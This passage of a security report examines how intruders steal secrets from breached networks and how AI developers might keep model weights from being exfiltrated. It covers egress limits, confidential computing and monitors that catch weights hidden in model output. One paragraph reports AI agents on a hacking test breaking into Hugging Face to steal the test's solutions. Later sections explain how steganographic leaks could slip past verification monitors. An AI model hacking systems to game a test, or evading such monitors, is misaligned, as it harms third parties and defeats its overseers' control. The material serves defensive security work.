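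The group, which Microsoft calls Storm-0558, had a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016. When someone logs in to a Microsoft service, Microsoft issues a token, a short message saying who they are, and signs it with a key like this one. The mail service then opens the mailbox of the person named in the token. Storm-0558 could therefore forge tokens in other people's names and read their mail without their passwords. Microsoft had meant the 2016 key only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in how it checked tokens let the key open government and company mailboxes too. Help Net Security's *A “cascade” of errors let Chinese hackers into US government inboxes* (2024) quotes the official review, which found that the key and the flaw together gave the group "full access to essentially any Exchange Online account". The group chose whose mail to read mainly according to its own interests, because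 Microsoft's controls did little to limit it.

The Cyber Safety Review Board, a federal panel of officials and industry experts, concluded in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion. Microsoft used to replace its consumer signing keys by hand, but it stopped in 2021 after a replacement caused a major outage, so the 2016 key still worked in 2023. The State Department, a victim of the intrusion, detected it on 15 June, before Microsoft did, and told the company, according to Global Relay's *CSRB says Microsoft security culture ‘inadequate’ after US government systems breached*. BTW Media adds that the department found the suspicious activity in enhanced logs of mailbox access, which Microsoft then sold only with its more expensive licences.

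Nobody has established how the group got the key. Duo, a security company, reports that the operation may have begun in 2021 with a single compromised device. By then, Microsoft had by its own account been practising "assume breach" for about twelve years. The theft is probably the best single piece of evidence for the claim about the asset, because a state-linked group obtained one of the most sensitive secrets of a rich and experienced defender. But the stolen key would have been of little use if Microsoft had kept replacing its keys, a remedy that the owner of stolen model weights doesn't have.

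The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the US government's human resources agency, also lost data it couldn't replace. Its background investigation files describe the relatives, debts and foreign contacts of people seeking security clearances. In March 2014 officials discovered an intruder in OPM's network and chose to watch it. They threw it out in late May, as it moved closer to the background files. They didn't know that a second intruder had logged in about three weeks earlier with a contractor's credentials. The second intruder stayed until April 2015 and took the background records of 21.5 million people, as well as 4.2 million personnel files and 5.6 million sets of fingerprints.

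A House of Representatives committee reported in 2016 that OPM could have delayed the theft, and might have prevented it, by requiring multifactor authentication sooner. The case counts against putting much faith in containment. OPM's defenders detected an intruder, studied the attack and carried out a planned eviction, much as the doctrine recommends, but still lost the files because they had missed a second intruder.

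RSA, a security company, made SecurID tokens, small devices that display a new login code every minute. Each token computes its codes from a secret number called a seed. In March 2011 attackers emailed a spreadsheet about recruitment to two small groups of RSA employees, and one employee opened it. The attackers then got into accounts with more access, collected data and sent it out. RSA's staff spotted the attack while it was under way but didn't stop the theft. The company at first said only that the attackers had taken information related to SecurID. Former employees later confirmed that this included the seeds.

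Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how an autonomous system of AI agents got into part of the company's infrastructure, which hosts AI models and datasets, in July 2026. The agents were running on OpenAI's models and were supposed to be taking a test of their hacking skills. According to OpenAI, the models inferred that Hugging Face might hold the test's solutions, and they "successfully found ways to gain access to secret information" that would help them cheat. They used two flaws in the software that processes datasets, one of which exposed credentials. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that the agents were active inside Hugging Face for about two and a half days, and that the only customer content they opened was five datasets that seemed related to such tests. Hugging Face detected and stopped them, but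 they had already reached the material they were looking for.

### Intruders who got less

Two months after the theft from RSA, someone used the stolen data in an attack on Lockheed Martin, where Hutchins and colleagues had just published their kill chain. RSA confirmed the connection in June. Lockheed said it detected the attack almost immediately and lost no customer, programme or employee data. One of its security directors, Steve Adegbite, later explained that the intruder had logged in with a business partner's valid credentials. Lockheed noticed the intrusion because the account was being used to look for data that had nothing to do with the partner's work.

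If that account is right, the intruder got past the login check and failed at the next stage. Adegbite credited the kill chain method, which his company had an interest in promoting, and nobody outside Lockheed has published a check of the account.

On 23 November 2023, Cloudflare, which carries and protects internet traffic for many websites, found an intruder on the server that ran its internal wiki, bug tracker and source code store. The intruder had used credentials stolen a few weeks earlier from Okta, a company that manages logins for other businesses. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cloudflare Suffers Breach After Failing to Rotate Stolen Okta Credentials* (2024) reports Cloudflare's admission that it "failed to rotate" them. Cloudflare had replaced thousands of credentials after the Okta breach but overlooked four, which it wrongly believed were unused.

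Cloudflare believes the intruder worked for a state and wanted "persistent and widespread access to Cloudflare's global network" (quoted in Dark Reading, 2024). The intruder didn't get that access, and Cloudflare's *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident* credits the company's access controls, its firewall rules and the physical security keys its staff use to log in. The intruder had installed a tool for keeping access to a server and had tried unsuccessfully to get from there to a new data centre in São Paulo that wasn't yet in use. Cloudflare cut off the intruder's access on 24 November.

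However, the intruder did take "some documentation and a limited amount of source code", as quoted in Computing's *Cloudflare's estate breached by suspected state-sponsored threat actors*. Of 11,904 code repositories (separate stores of program code), the intruder viewed 120, and Cloudflare decided to treat 76 of them as stolen. If the target had been one of those 76, the theft would have succeeded. Cloudflare's defences protected the production network, but the source code was on the server the intruder had already reached.

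The largest of these campaigns came to light in December 2020. Attackers, whom the US government later identified as Russian intelligence, had hidden malicious code in an update to Orion, a network-management product from SolarWinds. The attack resembled the third hypothetical attack in NSA's 2021 advisory, in which the intruder starts inside equipment the organisation trusts. Some 18,000 networks were affected, according to My TechDecisions. Duo reports that the attackers went on to compromise nine federal agencies and at least 100 private companies, which is roughly 0.6% of the number of affected networks.

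The attackers chose to leave most of the other 99.4% alone, probably because every extra victim made discovery more likely. In at least some networks, though, a firewall did stop them. CISA told Senator Ron Wyden in 2021 that it had seen victims whose firewalls blocked the Orion server from contacting the internet, and that the attackers got no further there. Designers could have chosen that restriction without knowing anything about this attack, by asking what the server needed to reach.

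Microsoft was one of the attackers' targets. In its final account, Microsoft (2021) says that in nearly all the code repositories they entered, the attackers viewed only a few individual files. From a small number of repositories they downloaded some components, including parts of Exchange and of Azure, its cloud platform. Microsoft inferred from their search terms that they were looking for secrets, such as passwords that would give them further access. It says this search failed because its rules forbid developers to store secrets in code. CRN's *SolarWinds Hackers Kept Going After Microsoft Until January* reports that Microsoft checked current and older versions of the code and found no live production credentials.

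Microsoft also said that losing the code itself did little harm, because its designers already assume that attackers know it. This is Kerckhoffs's rule applied to software, and it works because Microsoft relies on keeping keys and passwords secret instead.

| Intrusion | Apparent target | Did they get it? | What mattered most |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA, 2011 | Seeds for login tokens | Yes | Staff saw the theft under way but too late to stop it |
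| Lockheed Martin, 2011 | Unknown, presumably defence data | No, by Lockheed's account | Monitoring caught a partner's account behaving oddly |
| OPM, 2014–15 | Background investigation files | Yes | A contractor's credentials worked, and the eviction missed one intruder |
| Microsoft, 2020 | Secrets stored in source code | No, though they took some code | A ban on keeping secrets in code |
| Microsoft, 2023 | Officials' email | Yes | An old key still worked, and a flawed check accepted it |
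| Cloudflare, 2023 | Lasting access to its network | No, though they took some code | Access controls and hardware keys |
| Hugging Face, 2026 | Solutions to a test | Yes | Flaws in one program exposed credentials |

The intruders succeeded in four of the seven cases. These are famous cases rather than a representative sample, so they can't give a reliable success rate, but they help show what separated the successes from the failures. Where the intruders succeeded, the login or flaw they already had usually gave them access to the target too, or led to it in a few steps. Cloudflare's intruder needed something that the foothold didn't provide, and Microsoft's attackers in 2020 were searching a place where the company had been careful to leave nothing useful. Skill doesn't explain the difference well, since states or groups linked to them were probably behind both successes and failures.

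### How often testers reach the target

Red-team tests should give better success rates than news reports, because the testers know what they were trying to reach and whether they reached it. CISA has published accounts of several tests. In the one that began with emails to seven employees, the team reached neither of the two named servers. In a test of a federal agency, described in July 2024, the team took full control of the agency's Windows domain, and nobody at the agency noticed for about five months. In another, described that November, the team entered a critical infrastructure operator through a back door left over from someone else's security test, then compromised several of the sensitive business systems it had been told to target.

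That makes two tests in which the team targeted particular business systems, one a failure and one a success. CISA publishes tests that teach something, so even a longer series of these reports would not give a success rate for American organisations in general. The tests also differ from espionage in ways that could make success less or more likely. A red team's job is harder because it has a deadline and must not break anything. But its targets had weaknesses, such as a forgotten back door, that a company guarding one extremely valuable file might be more careful to remove.

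Results from the Defense Department are gloomier. In 2018 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed tests of weapon systems from 2012 to 2017. Testers had found weaknesses that could affect the mission of nearly all the systems under development that they examined. One team of two people needed an hour to get into a system and a day to take full control of it. Another team copied 100 gigabytes of data. Some programme officials dismissed the results as unrealistic. GAO thought the tests probably understated the problem, because testers had limited time and used fairly simple tools. GAO didn't report how many attempts reached a chosen asset, and its evidence is at least eight years old.

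Detection times are less direct evidence, but they matter because an intruder who stays longer can try more paths. Mandiant, an incident-response firm owned by Google, publishes yearly figures for "dwell time", the number of days between an intruder's arrival and the victim's discovery of them. The median fell from 416 days in the intrusions it investigated in 2011 to 11 days in those it investigated in 2024. Part of that improvement comes from a change in the attackers. Criminals who encrypt a company's files and demand a ransom announce themselves within days, which lowers the median.

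Among the 2024 cases, intruders' median stay was 5 days when the attackers told the victim, 10 days when the victim found them and 26 days when an outsider warned the victim. Spies can go undetected for much longer. In September 2025 Google's analysts reported that intruders using a back door called Brickstorm, whom they linked to China, had stayed in victims' networks for 393 days on average. The attackers in the SolarWinds campaign and OPM's second intruder were both inside for most of a year. The 11-day median is therefore the wrong planning figure for an organisation that expects attacks from a foreign intelligence service.

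Mandiant's sample consists of organisations that hired it after discovering an intrusion or being warned of one. Dwell time can't be measured until someone discovers the intrusion, so the longest stays are the most likely to be missing.

### What the public record leaves out

The figures and cases above all leave out thefts that the victim never noticed. They also leave out most uneventful footholds, such as a laptop that an attacker controlled for a day before an administrator wiped it. Companies rarely publish accounts of intrusions that came to nothing, and Cloudflare's is unusual for its detail.

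These two omissions bias the apparent success rate in opposite directions. Suppose, for illustration, that attackers gain 1,000 footholds and reach the target from 100 of them, for a true success rate of 10%.

- If the public hears of 20% of the thefts but only 2% of the failures, it sees 20 thefts and 18 failures, and the rate looks like 53%.
- If the thefts are stealthy and the public hears of only 5% of them, but of 10% of the failures, it sees 5 thefts and 90 failures, and the rate looks like 5%.

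Nobody knows which of these is closer to the truth. Large thefts of personal data tend to become public, since many laws require companies to tell the people affected. A company may have no such duty when a spy copies its trade secrets, and it may not know about the theft.

Victims also get things wrong when they do report. Microsoft's accounts of its own intrusions have changed several times:

- In December 2020, Microsoft (2020) said that one account had viewed source code. In February 2021 it added that the attackers had downloaded some.
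- In September 2023 it explained that Storm-0558 had probably found the signing key in a file saved when a system crashed. In March 2024 it conceded that it had found no such file containing the key.
- In January 2024 it reported that Russian intelligence had read the email of some of its senior staff, and said it had no evidence of access to source code. In March it reported that the intruders had used information from those emails to get into some of its source code repositories.

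We know about these corrections partly because Microsoft publishes more about its intrusions than most companies do. A company's first statement about an intrusion is usually an honest report of what investigators have found so far. But when a company says "we have found no evidence that the attacker took X", the attacker may still have taken it. The statement gives more reason to believe X wasn't taken if the company kept complete logs that the intruder couldn't alter.

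Researchers can detect theft without relying on victims by planting something only a thief would use. HD Moore of the security company Dragos sent nearly two million requests to companies that run AI models for others. Each request contained a unique secret, such as a working test key for a cloud account, and each secret went to only one provider. Attackers then used hundreds of the keys, some within hours. UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains* reports that he found signs of compromise at three or more hosting providers. That number is a minimum, because the method catches only thieves who try the keys.

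It can also mislead. Somebody repeatedly opened web links that Moore had hidden in requests to MiniMax, a Chinese AI developer. MiniMax replied that its security system had opened some of them to check for threats and that the company had found no evidence of customers' conversations reaching outsiders, according to The Standard's *Data from Chinese AI firm MiniMax accessed by unidentified parties, researcher says*. But automatic scanning doesn't obviously explain why one link, which Moore traced to a chat channel on a workplace messaging service, was opened there weeks later by devices in Beijing and Shanghai.

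### Has anyone stolen a frontier model's weights?

As of late November 2026, no developer of the most capable AI models had publicly confirmed that an intruder had stolen its weights, and no government had publicly established such a theft. Alper writes in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, a Reuters report from that autumn, that few cases of malicious theft of model weights are known.

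Weights have leaked in other ways. In early 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted the weights on a public forum. In January 2024 the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its customers had leaked an older model. Both cases show that weights are easy to spread once a company has given them to outsiders, but the people responsible already had access, so neither case tests what an intruder can do from a foothold.

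The nearest thing to a theft by intrusion happened at Fireworks AI, which runs models for more than 10,000 business customers. In early October 2026, somebody used the company's internal credentials to get into a number of customer accounts. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) quotes the company's finding that the breach affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" in a limited set of accounts. Greig's *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (2026) reports that later that month intruders got into a cloud provider that Fireworks used, and from there into Fireworks' development machines. Inc. Russia, a business magazine, lists model weights among the compromised data.

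These models belonged to Fireworks or its customers, and none of the three accounts mentions the weights of a leading developer's flagship model. Greig reports that a financially motivated criminal group carried out the first attack. Such a group would probably want customers' passwords and billing data more than half-trained models, so it seems to have taken the model files as part of a larger theft. Inc. Russia reports that in the same month an attacker used credentials exposed through Fireworks to publish a malicious extension for Cursor, a programming tool.

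In November an attacker exploited a flaw in the software that NEAR AI, another host, uses to run models, and could then run code on one of its servers. The Block's *NEAR AI says SGLang vulnerability exposed user account details in security breach* (2026) reports that the attacker downloaded the account details of about 100 users and could have watched requests, including confidential ones, as the server processed them. A server that runs a model normally has the model's weights in memory, so the attacker probably had access to a machine that held some. The Block doesn't list weights among the losses. If anybody could download the models, the attacker would have had no reason to steal them.

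The *New York Times* reported in 2024 that a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and took details of the company's technology from employees' discussions, but did not get into the systems where it builds and keeps its models. This fits the contrast Brass-Gershovich and colleagues draw, since research ideas are scattered through conversations and weights don't have to be shared that way.

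In July 2026 researchers from Hacktron, a security start-up, broke into OpenAI under its bug bounty programme, which permits outside testing. Tom's Hardware's *Hackers breach OpenAI using Claude tools* reports that they started from the company's public discussion forum, which ran on another firm's software. A weakness in the shared login system let them get from the forum into an employee's account, which was connected to OpenAI's private code. They submitted a harmless change as proof, then stopped and reported the flaws, which OpenAI fixed within 14 hours. They didn't look for the weights, so the test doesn't show whether they could have reached them. But a discussion forum should be about as far from a company's source code as any of its systems, and here access to one employee's account was enough to get from one to the other.

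News reports about Chinese companies "extracting" American models usually describe distillation, in which a developer sends a model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. The developer copies some of the model's abilities without getting any of its weights, and needs only the access customers have. In September 2026 NSA, the FBI and CISA warned that six China-based firms had done this on a large scale to models from four American companies, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) attributes much of China's apparent progress to "capabilities extracted from American models". Neither is evidence that anyone stole weights. If anything, a rival who can get part of what it wants by asking questions has somewhat less reason to attempt a risky theft.

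The lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that no theft has happened. Microsoft learned of the theft of its signing key only because the thieves used the key, which left traces in the State Department's logs. But running stolen weights on the thief's own computers leaves no traces on the owner's systems. A state that stole weights would also have good reasons to keep quiet.

Suppose an observer thought there was a 20% chance that some frontier model's weights had already been stolen, and that the public would have heard about such a theft 30% of the time. Hearing nothing should lower the 20% only to about 15%:

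(0.2 × 0.7) ÷ (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8) ≈ 0.15

The companies know more than the public does. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with China, wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI asking for data on their defences and on every known attempt by China or other hostile actors to get at their weights. Alper reports that none immediately replied to Reuters' requests for comment. Full answers would include failed attempts, which are almost entirely missing from the public record, but only those the companies noticed.

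## What can designing for breach do for AI model weights?

Suppose an intruder already controls one of the servers running an AI company's best model. Engineers who assume breach start there and ask what else the intruder needs to steal a usable copy of the weights.

An intruder needs time to steal weights because the files are very large. RAND's 2024 report on protecting weights put the size of frontier models in the terabytes. Copying that much data produces traffic that defenders can notice, whereas a password or a model's design could leave in a short email or an engineer's memory. Researchers use weights constantly, but few people need to read the whole file. RAND points out that most uses don't require it, so engineers can have researchers run the model through a restricted program that doesn't let them copy the weights. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*,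 Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) also point out that the servers that run the models mostly multiply matrices and produce text, so unusual activity should stand out more than it would on an office laptop.

In other ways weights are harder to guard than most secrets. A company can lock a design document away, but it has to keep a model's weights in the memory of many servers at all hours to answer customers. Those servers take requests from strangers, and Rinberg and colleagues write that hundreds of gigabytes a day often flow in and out of such data centres. A hardware module can sign a message without releasing its key, but an AI chip has to read the weights to compute with them. RAND recommended developing a similar module for AI models, which would let a server use weights it couldn't copy.

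### How long a copy takes

A model with one trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. Sending it at 1 gigabit per second takes about 4.4 hours. The table gives the time at slower speeds, and for a thief who first compresses the file by a factor of 16 or 100.

| Speed of the outgoing connection | Full file (2 TB) | 16 times smaller (125 GB) | 100 times smaller (20 GB) |
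|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 17 minutes | Under 3 minutes |
| 10 megabits per second | 18.5 days | 28 hours | 4.4 hours |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days | 11.6 days | 1.9 days |

Whether 185 days is long enough depends on how quickly defenders notice the intrusion. The intruders whom Google's analysts linked to China stayed in their victims' networks for 393 days on average, long enough to finish even the slowest transfer in the table. A limit on transfer speed therefore protects weights only if defenders also detect the intruder in time.

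The two right-hand columns come from *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026). Engineers usually compress a model so that it runs efficiently right away, and they can shrink it by a factor of about four without losing much quality. A thief can accept a damaged copy and repair it later with extra training. Brown and colleagues therefore replaced small groups of weights with the nearest entry from a short list of patterns. *Aggressive Compression* claims that thieves could shrink models by a factor of 16 to 100 with little loss.

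Their evidence for the lower figure is fairly good, but only for a small model. They compressed a model with 1.5 billion parameters to about 1.15 bits per parameter, and after the repair its score on a standard multiple-choice test fell only from 56.5% to 54.9%. With a model of 7 billion parameters and much less repair training, the strongest compression cut the score from 70.5% to 48.5%, on a test where guessing earns about 25%. The case for 100 rests on a 70-billion-parameter model whose weights changed little under heavy compression, but Brown and colleagues didn't fully evaluate what it could still do. They also found that larger models seemed easier to compress, which would make their weights easier to steal.

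Any limit on outgoing data has to leave room for ordinary traffic. One megabit per second allows about 11 gigabytes a day, far too little for a data centre that sends its customers hundreds. If the company allows 300 gigabytes a day, a week's allowance is enough to send out the full weight file. To use that allowance, the intruder has to take capacity that customers don't need or hide stolen data inside answers that the company meant to send anyway.

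Brown and colleagues calculated how long the hidden route would take for a model like OpenAI's GPT-4, which they assume has 1.8 trillion parameters. The thief opens many customer accounts, and the hijacked server hides pieces of the file in the answers it sends them:

days needed = (size of file × compression) ÷ (output per account per day × number of accounts × share of output that can carry hidden data)

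Brown and colleagues assume 200,000 accounts, each receiving ten pages of text a day, with a tenth of that text available for hidden data. By the formula, stealing the file would take about 188 days if the thief first shrinks it 32 times, and about 16 years without compression. They also assume that defenders have a 0.1% chance of noticing on any given day, so the thief would finish undetected about 83% of the time with the compressed file and 0.2% of the time without compression.

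The results depend heavily on the assumptions. If the defenders' daily chance were 1%, the 83% would fall to 15%. But if each account also received one picture a day, exfiltrating the compressed file would take under four days. Adding half an hour of video and half an hour of audio would cut that to about seven minutes. A company that sells video from the same servers that hold its best model loses most of the protection that the file's size provides.

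A thief can also avoid a limit altogether:

- **Several channels.** A limit of 1 megabit per second on each server adds up to 1 gigabit per second across 1,000 servers, and 2 terabytes again take 4.4 hours. Rinberg and colleagues describe an attack in which 10,000 servers each leak one ten-thousandth of the weights. The limit has to apply to everything that leaves the data centre.
- **Physical removal.** Two terabytes fit on a drive that a person can carry in a pocket. Guards, searches and a ban on unauthorised devices can stop this, but a network limit can't.
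- **Changing the limit.** If the limit is a setting in software, an administrator can raise it for one night, and so can an intruder with the administrator's account. RAND asks companies that face capable states to enforce it in hardware.
- **Another copy.** RAND warns that a thief can take a less secure copy of the weights, however well the company guards the main one. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a talk by a specialist in protecting AI data centres, said that some developers' researchers still kept weights on their own laptops.

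### Limits on outgoing data

In May 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced that it had put limits of this kind on the systems that hold its weights. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) calls the limits preliminary and the more experimental part of over 100 new security controls. The company expected eventually to make them tight enough that a thief would find it very difficult to finish before someone noticed, "even if an attacker has otherwise significantly compromised our systems", in the words of the announcement. This applies "assume breach" directly to the weights, because the control should work after the other controls have failed. In 2025 it was still an aim, and Anthropic published no figure for the limit that would let an outsider calculate how long a theft would take.

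To limit the data leaving its systems, Anthropic first had to find out what was leaving and why, and it reports that this had already improved its ability to detect and respond to intruders. The company also began requiring a second person to approve any employee's access to the weights. The employee logs in with a physical security key and gives a reason, and the permission expires automatically. Anthropic added that it might eventually have to keep weights on networks with no outside connection.

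The experts RAND interviewed disagreed heatedly about limits on output. Some thought they were extremely useful and would lose a company little business, while others thought they were ineffective and very harmful to legitimate customers. The figures from Brown and colleagues suggest that a service that sends mostly text can operate under a limit that would hinder a thief, but a service that sends video probably can't.

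A company could also send less data for the same answers. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) starts from the fact that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes over its connections, whatever method they used. Text compresses very well and weights are generally harder to compress, so compressing outgoing text could lower the limit without cutting customers off. The paper also proposes that the most capable models only answer short questions from a weaker model, which would write the full reply. The work of Brown and colleagues reduces some of this advantage, because a thief who can tolerate damage can compress weights much further than an engineer normally would.

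### Keeping weights unreadable on a hijacked server

Confidential computing is meant to protect the readable copy of the weights in a server's memory, even from an intruder who controls the operating system. The chip isolates a region of memory so that neither the operating system nor data centre staff can read it. In a step called attestation, the chip sends the owner of the weights a signed statement of what it is and what software it has started. The owner releases the decryption key only if that software is on an approved list. An intruder who controls the rest of the server then sees only encrypted data. Credential Guard protects Windows logins in a similar way.

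The experts consulted by RAND overwhelmingly agreed that this was the next step for protecting weights, though RAND judged the technology not yet ready for production use in mid-2024. Nearly two years later, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, described three gaps that remained in commercial AI chips:

- On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the isolation of memory and the checking of software depend on a protected area in the server's main processor. A flaw in that processor would therefore expose weights on the AI chip as well.
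- The makers of commercial chips leave physical attacks out of what they promise to resist. Someone who can open the server and attach equipment to it is outside the guarantee, which matters to a developer that rents space in other companies' data centres.
- Current chips don't stop a "composition attack", in which an intruder runs only approved operations but in a harmful order. For example, one approved routine might copy weights into a shared area, and another might send whatever is in that area across the network.

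A 2024 research design called Ascend-CC does not require trust in the main processor, and it also checks the order of operations. A developer could instead allow only a fixed set of programs that it has verified individually and in combination. This would need no help from the chip maker but would complicate the developer's own engineering. New security features take years to reach a chip, so Thiergart and colleagues want developers to press manufacturers for them now.

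### Checking the answers for smuggled weights

Even a chip that is otherwise perfectly isolated has to send out answers, and an intruder who has corrupted the software that produces them can hide data in those answers. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every possible token a probability, and the software uses a random number to pick one. Suppose "big" and "large" are about equally likely next words. A corrupted server can write "big" to send a 0 and "large" to send a 1. A customer working with the intruder can recover the bits from the reply, while anyone else sees ordinary prose. Hiding a message inside an innocent one is called steganography.

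The defence relies on the fact that the software computes its random numbers from a starting value called a seed. Another computer with the same model, question and seed should therefore choose the same tokens. In the scheme that Rinberg and colleagues propose, a gateway records every question, answer and seed, and a separate, trusted server reruns a random sample and compares the results. An intruder who doesn't want to trip the check can send information only by choosing among the answers that would pass. If only one would pass, the intruder can send nothing. If eight would pass, the choice conveys at most three bits, because 2³ = 8. In general, the limit in bits is the base-2 logarithm of the number of answers that would pass.

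More than one answer has to pass, because even an uncompromised server can give different answers to the same request. Chips round numbers as they add them, and the order of addition varies with how busy the chips are. When two tokens are almost tied, a tiny difference in rounding can change which one is chosen. Rinberg and colleagues estimated how much variation occurs without an attack and set a threshold accordingly. On one open model with 30 billion parameters, they cut the information that an intruder could smuggle out to less than 0.5% of what it would otherwise be. For a 1-terabyte model and a company that sends out 1,000 gigabytes a day, the theft would then take more than 200 days instead of about one.

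They argue that a thief must either move fast and risk detection or move so slowly that the model may have lost its value by the time the last piece arrives. They don't claim that every slow leak will be caught. The guarantee also depends on the verification server being honest, the records being tamper-evident, and the intruder being unable to predict which answers the server will rerun. The intruder must also have no physical access and no way to signal outside the text, such as by varying how long each reply takes. An engineer who assumes that the intruder could be anywhere would want to know how well the company protects the verification server, which also needs a copy of the weights.

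*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, October 2026) reports tests of the same kind of check on four open models. Warr, who works at Anthropic, also co-wrote the 2025 paper. Honest servers produced at least one mismatched token in 41% to 87% of complete answers, so a single mismatch is weak evidence of theft. Used as a hard alarm, the 2025 rule went off for nearly every honest server and missed the cruder of two attacks. This was a hard test of the rule, because Rinberg and colleagues had planned for security staff to review discrepancies and had left open how to combine evidence from many answers.

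The new monitor combines the evidence by keeping a running score, which starts at 1. After each answer it multiplies the score by

1 + λ(A − q)

where A is 1 if the answer contains a mismatch of a suspicious kind and 0 if it doesn't, q is an upper estimate of how often honest answers contain one, and λ sets how boldly the monitor bets that something is wrong. Suppose q is 2% and λ is 25, the largest value the rules allow in that case. A suspicious answer multiplies the score by 25.5, and a clean one halves it. For an honest server that really does produce suspicious answers 2% of the time, the average multiplier is

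(0.02 × 25.5) + (0.98 × 0.5) = 1

so its score doesn't tend to grow. A mathematical result known as Ville's inequality then limits the chance that such a score ever reaches 200, the alarm level, to 1 in 200, however long the monitor runs. Allowing for errors in estimating q, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1%. This holds as long as customers go on asking the kinds of question on which the company calibrated the monitor, and a change in the serving software can require new calibration.

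The monitor works better against an intruder who can't see the seed, because that intruder doesn't know which token the trusted server will expect and makes mistakes that rounding can't explain. The monitor caught every attack of this kind in the tests, after a median of 6 to 14 answers. An intruder who has the seed can limit deviations to near-ties, where honest servers also deviate. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues caught that intruder on a 32-billion-parameter model at about 0.026 bits per token, after a median of 85 answers. On a 30-billion-parameter model, they never caught the intruder within 250 answers, even at 0.03 bits per token, the highest rate they tried on that model.

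Stealing a whole model at those rates would be very slow. Suppose, for illustration, that a company produces one trillion tokens a day and the thief's accounts receive 0.2% of them. At 0.03 bits per token, the thief collects 60 million bits a day. Stealing a 2-terabyte model would then take about 46 years if it were compressed to a sixteenth of its size, and about 7 years if it were compressed to a hundredth.

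Small secrets get no such protection, because at 0.01 bits per token a 256-bit encryption key can leak in about 25,600 tokens, or some 19,000 words of conversation. If that key decrypts the stored weights, it is worth nearly as much as the weights to anyone who can also get the encrypted file. An engineer who relies on checking answers should therefore keep such keys in hardware, away from the servers that generate the answers.

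### Which attackers developers plan for

RAND's 2024 report supplied the vocabulary that people in this field now use to say how well a company protects its weights. It defines five security levels by the attackers that a system can probably stop:

- **SL1:** amateurs.
- **SL2:** professionals who make a moderate effort or aim at no one in particular. A company at this level gets the basics right everywhere and keeps all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems.
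- **SL3:** criminal syndicates and insiders. It needs two independent layers of security, and staff reach the weights only through software that makes copying harder.
- **SL4:** most routine operations by the leading cyber powers. It needs four layers, including hardware limits on output, and confidential computing where available.
- **SL5:** most of the operations to which the top cyber powers give the highest priority. It needs eight layers, and the company keeps weights on a completely isolated network except when it is using them to serve customers.

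RAND first applies the doctrine at its third security level, where it writes that "one must assume that attackers have unexpected access or capabilities". Above that level, it no longer relies on software for the most critical checks. It also stated that SL5, the fifth level, was "currently not possible", and that nobody could use off-the-shelf products and standard practice to defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state.

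That judgement is the closest RAND's report comes to predicting that weights will be stolen, but the 32 experts RAND interviewed disagreed widely. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others claimed that no system could ever do much to stop a top state's highest-priority operation. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights, with some insisting on the low tens. Outsiders would find it hard to settle whether defences can stop top states, because the best evidence would be operations that states keep secret.

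In her May 2025 talk, Thiergart said that, by her own estimate, most frontier developers were finishing SL2 or approaching SL3, and perhaps a few had begun on SL4. The companies don't publish the information that would confirm this. Thiergart leads a group that campaigns for stronger security, though her work brings her into contact with the companies' security staff.

Anthropic's stated target at the time is more precise. Under its third safety level, a name that resembles RAND's SL3 but doesn't mean quite the same, the company aimed to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". The target covered criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and state programmes that attack widely without singling anyone out. Anthropic put these attackers out of scope:

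- state programmes that specifically target the company, for instance with new methods of attack;
- roughly ten non-state groups with comparable resources;
- insiders who have access to the systems that process weights, or who can request it, and insiders whom a state has recruited.

Anthropic's reason was that the model shouldn't much increase those attackers' ability to do harm, which it expected further testing to confirm. It never claimed that they couldn't get in. Under RAND's definitions, this means that in May 2025 a leading developer had adopted breach-tolerant controls without promising that they would keep its weights from a foreign intelligence service that wanted them. This was one company's position at one date, and it doesn't give a probability of theft.

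The most detailed plan for stopping such a state is the *SL5 Standard* by Thiergart and colleagues, a preliminary draft from March 2026. It comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that Thiergart helps lead. The draft assumes an attacker comparable to 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, working for years with up to $1 billion. It keeps development, training and internal use on a network with no outside connection. Within that network, the weights are held in "weight enclaves", each in a single building, where only approved and signed software can run. A physical device limits how much data can leave an enclave, to prevent theft of the weights "even if other security measures fail".

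The limit has considerable drawbacks. Anything larger has to travel on encrypted physical media, which again gives a person a way to carry the weights out, so the draft also calls for two people to be present and for buildings that meet the standards for handling classified material. Training one model across several sites might become impossible. Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether private companies can vet their staff well enough without government help, or whether encrypted links between distant sites would withstand an attack by a state.

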